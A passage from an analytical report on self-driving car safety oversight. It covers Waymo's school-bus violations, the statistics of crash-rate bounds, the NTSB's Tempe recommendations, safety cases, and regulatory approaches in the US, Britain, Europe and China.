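These counts are good for detecting faults. Twelve citations and the company's own monitoring exposed the school-bus fault within weeks, whereas waiting for an injury might have taken years. A drop in the counts is much weaker evidence that fewer people will die, because that inference assumes the ratio of counted events to deaths stays the same, and a repair can change it.

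The number of hard stops would have been a misleading measure of safety in Uber's test cars. The one-second delay before emergency braking would have tended to reduce the count while making the car more dangerous to Elaine Herzberg. Removing the delay and letting the car brake harder could have saved lives but raised the count, so a developer who judged both changes by hard braking alone would have preferred the delay.

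The school-bus violations raise a similar problem. Waymo argued in its recall filing that its sensors and software for detecting pedestrians worked fully while its cars were passing buses. If so, an illegal pass by a Waymo may be less likely to kill a child than one by a distracted driver, and the ratio for human drivers would overstate the danger. But in the Santa Monica collision, a Waymo braked for a child and still hit her.

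The filing cites 12 passings and no collisions. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 3/12, or 25%, on the chance of a collision in each passing (the exact figure is 22%). Nobody believes the risk was that high, but 12 passings are too few to show that it was low.

Citations also depend on somebody seeing the violation, so a car that passes a bus without cameras may not be cited. The bus in the January incident had cameras on its stop arms, which gave investigators a record independent of Waymo. For a reliable check, a school district and Waymo could agree in advance on a set of camera-equipped buses, count every encounter with a Waymo, and publish how often the cars stopped and how often they passed.

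### New software and new cities

The school-bus fault began when the August 2025 release changed the predictions that the feature for priority vehicles relied on, making the feature dangerous without any change to the feature itself. A test in July might have correctly found that the cars waited for school buses, but that result would have been out of date by mid-September. Regression tests can catch such a fault, but only if they include a bus that the software might classify as blocked by the car.

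Strictly, then, each new release sets *n* back to zero. If Waymo put out a major release every six weeks, each would cover 12 million miles at two million miles a week. Even with no deaths, the upper bound for a single release would be 25 deaths per 100 million miles, about 23 times the national average, which is too high to confirm that the release is safe.

A developer therefore has to combine the records of many releases, which assumes that later releases are no more dangerous than earlier ones. It can support this assumption by showing that a release did not change the relevant code and did equally well in the old tests. This is harder when the release includes retrained software. School-bus violations are frequent enough that Waymo can restart its count after each release, at least while schools are in session.

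A new city changes the mix of situations the cars meet, just as a new release changes the software. Suppose the cars have met 3,000 stopped buses in one city without passing any, and that 5% of the encounters in the next city are of a kind that never occurred in the first, such as a bus on the far side of a five-lane road. The first city's record provides no evidence about those encounters. If the cars failed in all of them, the failure rate in the new city would be 5%, which is 50 times the upper bound of 0.1% calculated from the first city's record.

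Fleet growth also makes raw counts misleading. Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold to 20,000 cars, according to a headline in Claims Journal. If it does, violations will rise about fivefold unless the cars commit fewer per mile. When the rate falls but the total still rises, a regulator that looked only at the total might conclude that a good repair had failed, and a company that quoted only the rate could report an improvement even though more children had a car drive past their school bus.

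A failure in one city is more likely to be repeated in another than a success is, because all the cars share the software but the roads differ. California's order applies only within the state, but when Waymo responded to it, the company also suspended freeway driving in its other freeway markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these as Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

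## How findings become rules and standards

California could order Waymo off its freeways because driverless cars need a state permit to operate there. The NTSB issues no permits, so after its Tempe investigation it could only write to organizations and recommend changes. In letters dated 11 December 2019, the NTSB (2019) made six recommendations and asked for replies within 90 days. The Eno Center for Transportation explained that the Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, must answer such letters in writing but does not have to follow the recommendations. Many of the department's refusals concern cost. Federal agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of a safety rule, while the NTSB can recommend one without doing so.

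### The six Tempe recommendations

The table shows their status. The open items come from NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, last updated on 21 April 2026, and the closing dates from NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

| Number | Recipient | Request | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Make developers submit a safety self-assessment report if they test on public roads | Open, unacceptable response |
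| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate the reports, including how developers monitor their operators | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators | Open, awaiting response |
| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have experts evaluate each application before granting a permit | Open, awaiting response |
| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to do what the NTSB asked of Arizona | Closed 15 December 2020 |
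| H-19-52 | Uber | Finish its safety management system | Closed 26 April 2024 |

NHTSA declined both of the Board's recommendations in a letter of 6 March 2020 (NHTSA, 2020). It said it knew of no consensus among developers on how to judge the safety of the information in such reports. It called voluntary disclosure "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety, and promised to revisit the question once there was more agreement. It also asked the Board to classify this as an acceptable response, but the Board did not.

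When the Board published its report, other developers could still test in Arizona as Uber had, with one operator and no special conditions. More than six years after the Board sent Arizona its two recommendations, both were still labeled "Awaiting response", which the Board normally uses until a recipient first replies.

The administrators' association had published guidelines in May 2018, two months after the crash. It advised each state to name a lead agency and set up a committee on automated vehicles, but did not advise states to require developers to submit a safety plan for the committee's approval. The association issued a second edition in September 2020, and the Board closed its recommendation three months later. The association can only advise states, so its cooperation did not bind any of them.

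The Board closed its recommendation to Uber more than three years after Uber had sold its self-driving division. The Board's summary lists the closing dates but not whether the Board was satisfied, though Uber is unlikely to have finished a safety management system for a division it no longer owned. None of the four recommendations that would have placed a legal duty on every developer testing in Arizona or nationwide had succeeded by April 2026.

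### Why the NTSB wanted plans before testing

In the United States, NHTSA traditionally regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. Test cars don't fit this division well because the software and the operator share the driving. Uber broke no federal standard by switching off Volvo's automatic braking, since no standard required cars to have it. Arizona held the operator only to the rules that applied to any motorist.

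NHTSA's guidance named 12 areas of safety, such as detecting objects and recording data, and encouraged developers to publish a report on them. By late 2019 only 16 developers had published one, while 62 held California testing permits. *Regulators, Mount Up* (The Truth About Cars, 2019) quotes Ensar Becic, an NTSB investigator, as saying that some of the reports "read like marketing brochures". NHTSA published no evaluation of the reports, so developers gained little by writing frank ones.

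The Board accepted that nobody had a standard measure of how well a car perceives its surroundings, and argued that this made it more important to examine a developer's safeguards as a whole. It did not ask NHTSA to certify that the software drove well. This answers much of NHTSA's objection, because an official can see that a company has one person in the car and nobody checking the video without an agreed score for perception. The lack of agreed measures is a much better reason to hesitate when deciding whether a finished car is ready to drive with nobody inside.

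It is less certain that a review would have prevented the Tempe crash. Uber's plan would probably have described a phone ban, a three-week training course and spot checks of video, all of which existed. To discover that Uber had kept almost no records of the spot checks, a reviewer would have had to ask for them.

Pennsylvania offers some evidence that reviewers do ask developers for more information. State officials told the NTSB that the crash and Uber's way of testing had "significantly influenced" the testing guidance they published in July 2018, which is the clearest documented effect of the crash on a public rule. Under the guidance, developers had to describe how they would deal with tired or inattentive operators, and those testing above 25 mph needed either a second person in the front or enhanced training for a single operator. Applying was voluntary, but all six developers testing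 in the state applied, and officials asked each of them for more information or clarification.

Pennsylvania's and NHTSA's schemes were both voluntary, so take-up probably differed because of what developers received in return. Companies wanted Pennsylvania's permit because it served as a stamp of approval. In 2022, the state passed a law that made certification compulsory and allowed cars with nobody inside.

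The NTSB made its case again in *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021). NHTSA's next proposal, in January 2025, was AV STEP, a national programme to review automated vehicles and collect data from their makers. It would supply the evaluation the NTSB had asked for, but only for companies that volunteered. NACTO, an association of city transport officials, objected in *Cities Deserve a Say in AV STEP Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* that cities needed a stronger role.

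In a July 2026 interview, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described a different approach (*US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, Claims Journal, 2026). The agency plans to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them, and to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. It is also removing requirements written for human drivers, such as a manual brake pedal. The tests may show whether a car stops for a school bus, but they would reveal little about how a company supervises the operators of a car still in development, which was the subject of the Tempe recommendations.

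### Guidance for safety operators

Uber could have drawn on J3018, the guidelines SAE International had published in March 2015, three years before the crash, for testing prototype automated vehicles on public roads. The guidelines covered how to train and oversee operators, choose routes and move gradually from simple roads to harder ones. But they were voluntary, and Arizona did not require developers to follow them.

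SAE revised J3018 in September 2019 and again in December 2020. Ford, General Motors and Toyota had founded the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium with SAE in April 2019, and that November the group published its own guidance on the same subject. This document, its first on best practices, dealt with how to select, train and oversee the people who supervise test cars.

The dates don't support a direct link between the NTSB's Tempe recommendations and the consortium's guidance. The consortium released its guidance in the same month that the NTSB voted on its report, so it must have written most of it earlier. None of the six recommendations was addressed to SAE or the consortium. The crash itself is a more plausible influence, since every developer knew about it by then and the guidance addresses the weaknesses it exposed. But that overlap is weak evidence, because any guidance on test drivers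 would cover training and oversight. Drafting minutes that discussed Tempe would be much stronger evidence, as the Pennsylvania officials' statement is.

### What a safety case contains

UL 4600 is a standard for safety cases, published in April 2020 by UL, an American organisation that tests products and writes safety standards. UL developed it with Edge Case Research, a company co-founded by Philip Koopman, who led the drafting. The standard was already going through approval when the NTSB completed its Tempe report, and it would not have governed Uber's tests because it covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. There is therefore little reason to regard it as a product of the investigation.

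The standard requires the developer to make specific safety claims and support each one with an argument and evidence. It also lists hazards and mistakes that the developer must consider, and requires an independent assessor to check the argument. It does not set a pass mark, such as a maximum number of crashes per million miles.

The developer also has to choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim is still true once the cars are on the road. The table applies the idea to Uber's programme. The author wrote the claims in it because Uber had no such document in March 2018.

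| Claim | Evidence needed | What would show it was false |
|---|---|---|
| Operators watch the road throughout a trip | Regular video checks, with a record of those that find nothing | 18 operators caught breaking the phone rule in eleven months |
| An operator can take over safely while the software holds back braking | Reaction times measured on a track, with no alert | Most operators needing more than a second |
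| The software predicts the paths of people crossing away from crosswalks | Track tests and replays of real encounters | An operator braking for a jaywalker whom the software expected to stand still |
| Another safeguard works if the operator fails | Tests with an operator who does nothing | A crash in which nothing else would have braked |

Uber had the evidence in the first row before Elaine Herzberg died, but its managers treated each of the 18 cases as a disciplinary matter. In a safety case, those cases would have undermined a claim on which the emergency-braking rules depended, and someone would have had to decide whether the cars could stay on the road.

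An incident should lead to a similar review:

1. The developer finds the claims that the incident contradicts.
2. It traces every other claim that relies on them.
3. It restricts any driving that the remaining argument no longer supports.
4. It changes the car, the procedures or the claim, and collects new evidence.
5. An independent assessor checks the revised argument before the restriction ends.

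The second step is easy to neglect. In Austin, for example, a Waymo passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. The claim that the car stops for school buses had come to depend on the claim that agents recognise them, and repairing the software's priorities did not make the agents better at recognising them.

Safety cases have failed in other industries. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. A developer that wants to launch a service is tempted to do the same. Independent assessment helps, but the developer usually pays the assessor, as Cruise paid the firms that investigated it.

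### New recommendations after the Ford crashes

After investigating the two Ford crashes, the NTSB (2026) issued six new recommendations on 14 April. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation, including maximum speeds based on what a system can handle. It asked NHTSA to require new cars with Level 2 systems to have a data link that alerts the manufacturer to reportable crashes, a record of what the automation was doing, and driver monitoring without the two weaknesses found in Ford's system. It asked Ford to correct those weaknesses, tighten BlueCruise's limits on speeding, and let BlueCruise run only when automatic emergency braking is switched on.

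The Board also closed several older recommendations. Three of them, issued in 2017 after the Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, asked the government to define the data that automated cars should record and report. The Board closed these three as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded", meaning it had given up on them and replaced them with a new request. Investigators in San Antonio still lacked data that the Board had requested more than six years before the crash there.

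In two more recommendations, from 2020, the Board asked for performance standards for driver monitoring and a requirement to meet them. In its reply that year, NHTSA (2020) noted that a Level 2 driver is expected to remain "fully and continuously engaged". This describes the driver's duty fairly but doesn't help make drivers perform it. The Board closed both recommendations as "Acceptable Action/Superseded", where "acceptable" describes the agency's efforts and doesn't mean that the cars have changed. But it also found that the United States still urgently needed such standards.

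In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA to evaluate how well companies testing automated vehicles planned for school buses. Five years later, Waymo's cars began illegally passing school buses in Atlanta and Austin. The recommendation is still open, and the Board found NHTSA's response unacceptable. Adopting the recommendation might not have prevented the violations, because a single review before the faulty software release of August 2025 might have found nothing wrong. But a reviewer might have asked how Waymo would retest its cars around school buses after each change.

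Some recommendations do lead to rules, but slowly. The NTSB first asked for tests of collision-warning systems in 1995. In 2024 NHTSA issued a standard requiring automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks, due to take effect in 2029. According to the NTSB, the standard's performance requirements cover the conditions of both Ford crashes, which probably exceeded what the cars' own systems could handle.

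NHTSA can be slow to issue a rule even when Congress orders one. A 2021 law required the agency to mandate technology that detects drunk or otherwise impaired drivers, with a final rule due in November 2024. NHTSA missed the deadline, and in March 2026 the Board found that the delay continued to endanger the public. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, Homendy complained that American carmakers are allowed to test driver assistance to their own standards, while European regulators set performance requirements for it.

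### Britain, Europe and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorise a vehicle before its users can legally treat it as self-driving. The government must set safety principles intended to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is close to the standard Koopman applied to the Santa Monica collision. A company must be responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives.

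The Act also creates statutory inspectors who, like the NTSB, investigate incidents to reduce future risk and do not assign blame. They cover only automated vehicles and have legal powers to enter premises and demand information. Their remit concerns authorised vehicles, so a prototype with a safety operator, like Uber's, may fall outside it. The government planned to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027, so the inspectors have no record yet to compare with the NTSB's.

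European countries approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, whereas American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Under a 2022 European Union regulation on fully automated vehicles, manufacturers also have duties after approval. They must report within a month any serious safety problem that needs a remedy, and send the authorities a yearly account of how the system has performed. United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor their cars in use, report critical incidents and correct gaps in safety. Regulation 171 applies monitoring and reporting duties to Level 2 assistance. In January 2026, UN specialists endorsed a broader regulation on automated driving that combines a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and in-service reporting.

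Reports under these duties go to the authority that approved the vehicle, which can then reconsider its approval. In the United States, NHTSA receives crash reports sooner, within five days for serious cases under the Standing General Order, but it has no earlier approval to reconsider and must instead show that there is a defect.

China acted much faster after a fatal crash on 29 March 2025. A Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h (72 mph) on an expressway in Anhui province with driver assistance on when it approached roadworks that closed its lane. Xiaomi said the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow down, the driver took over, and the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h within a few seconds of the warning. Three university students died.

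Less than three weeks later, the industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise driver assistance as "autonomous" or "smart" driving and to stop testing unfinished features on their customers. It also tightened control of over-the-air software updates. Xiaomi recalled nearly 117,000 cars that September because their highway assistance might not recognise or respond adequately to some extreme situations. That month the ministry also published a draft compulsory standard for driver assistance, which would require driver monitoring, scenario tests and data recording from 2027.

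The restrictions on advertising were sensible whatever the investigation found, because a driver who trusts a system too much is less likely to be ready to take over. British law also restricts marketing that could make people think an ordinary car drives itself. China's control of updates is harder to assess because it can stop a company from hiding a defect in a routine update, but it can also delay the repair.

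### Bills in Congress

Two bills would write safety cases into American law. The first is the SELF DRIVE Act, which could be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of automated vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. A House subcommittee approved it 12 to 11 on 10 February 2026. Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted against it, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026).

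*Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (Bilirakis, 2026), the text before the subcommittee, would require a safety case for each version of an automated driving system. The manufacturer would have to describe the system and its operational design domain, explain its hazard analysis, set out how it judged performance, and show that the car met a list of competencies, including responding properly to any vulnerable road user likely to be nearby. Uber could not easily have left jaywalkers out of its safety case, because it was training its operators to expect them.

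The text then lists four things that a safety case "may" include: the company's safety management system, its control of software changes, its monitoring of cars in use, and what it has learned from incidents. These optional parts are the most relevant to the failures at Uber and Waymo. The NTSB's only recommendation to Uber was about safety management, and a software change caused Waymo's cars to start passing school buses. Requiring a new safety case for each version would force a company to reassess safety after a change, but not after an incident.

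NHTSA would see a safety case only if it asked for one, so the bill does not create a pre-approval requirement. The agency would have until 30 September 2027 to issue the detailed standard and would have to explain any delay to Congress. The bill would also improve on the Standing General Order by requiring companies to report how many miles their systems drive each quarter, which would let outsiders calculate crash rates for developers other than Waymo.

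The dispute is largely about the powers states would lose. The bill would override state laws on automated vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, called some of the proposals before the subcommittee "anti-consumer gifts to industry". Depending on the final wording, a federal law could remove the permit power that California used against Waymo in November before any federal regulator had a comparable power.

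The second bill covers trucks and has wider support. A House committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill, by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes its main provisions, but despite the title, the full House had not yet voted. The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard under which manufacturers use a safety case to show that an automated truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Vehicles carrying dangerous goods, or mainly carrying children, would need a human operator on board.

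Time spent monitoring an automated truck would count as driving time under the limits on drivers' hours. The federal limit for truck drivers is 11 hours, far longer than the four hours per shift that Uber allowed at the wheel after the Tempe crash. Vasquez was distracted well before reaching either limit, so shorter hours would need to be combined with better supervision.

House leaders postponed the floor vote on the transport bill until after August (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*), although existing transport programmes were due to expire on 30 September. In mid-November, petitioners were still urging Democrats to abandon the bill (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

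### State permits

For now, states decide who may drive, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that they had taken varied approaches with limited guidance from NHTSA. California has separate permits for testing with an operator, testing without one, and public service. Before testing without an operator, a company must test the car in controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads, and it must monitor the car remotely during the driverless tests. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which gives the state another record of failures.

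Texas began requiring state authorisation for driverless commercial vehicles in May 2026 but relies heavily on companies' own statements that their vehicles meet the conditions. In Washington, DC, a bill to allow automated vehicles stalled in committee in November amid concerns about jobs and safety (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*). States are also writing rules for automated trucks in the face of public opposition and lawsuits (Chenoweth, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*).

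A permit can also encourage unsafe behaviour if the state uses a poor measure of safety. California long required developers to report how often their systems disengaged. The NTSB cited the criticism that a company could improve its figures by making its software slower to hand over control, which might be more dangerous.

### The argument over pre-approval

The argument for reviewing developers before they test is that other road users bear much of the risk without having agreed to it. A recall or suspension comes only after someone has discovered the danger, sometimes because a vehicle has hit a person. Writing a plan for review also costs little compared with building a self-driving car. Uber had 40 test vehicles in Tempe and more than 1,000 employees in its self-driving division, so it could have afforded to write a plan and wait for an answer.

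A benefit-cost analysis may not support even this. The Department of Transportation values a prevented death at roughly $13 million. Only one person in the United States is known to have died after a test vehicle struck them, so a rule that would have prevented that death would have been worth about $1.5 million a year since 2018. By this report's rough estimate, only a small programme would pay for itself. But the estimate leaves out injuries and assumes that testing will stay as limited as it has been, which is unlikely now that companies are developing automated trucks.

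Requiring approval for a finished system is harder. No company can drive the hundreds of millions of miles needed to compare death rates before regulators allow its cars on the road. An official would have to rely on simulations, track tests and the quality of the company's argument, and might approve a dangerous car or reject a safe one. NHTSA was right that, in 2020, experts had not agreed on how to make this judgement. But a safety case can at least show where the evidence is weak, and a regulator can limit the first permit to conditions where the evidence is strongest.

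Delay could also lead to more deaths if the new cars are safer. Human driving kills about one person every 100 million miles, so if automated cars halved that risk, delaying a fleet that drives 100 million miles a year by one year would lead to about half an extra death on average. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, so if automated cars drove a tenth of all American miles at half the risk, a year's delay would lead to nearly 2,000 extra deaths. The argument against delay is therefore weak for a company's first small fleet and becomes much stronger as a proven system expands.

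Requiring approval of every software release would be the worst form of pre-approval, because it would delay repairs as well as new features. Waymo updated its whole fleet in under two weeks after finding the school-bus fault. If a regulator had taken three months to approve the update, the cars would have kept running the faulty software around children for that long. But a permit with no further reviews would have allowed the August release that caused the fault. A reasonable compromise is to let companies install urgent repairs at once and report them, but require a review before they expand to faster roads or remove the operator.

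Both safety reviews and crashes can delay testing. Pennsylvania asked Uber for more information before letting it return to the road, but the Tempe crash had already kept the company's cars off public roads for nine months.
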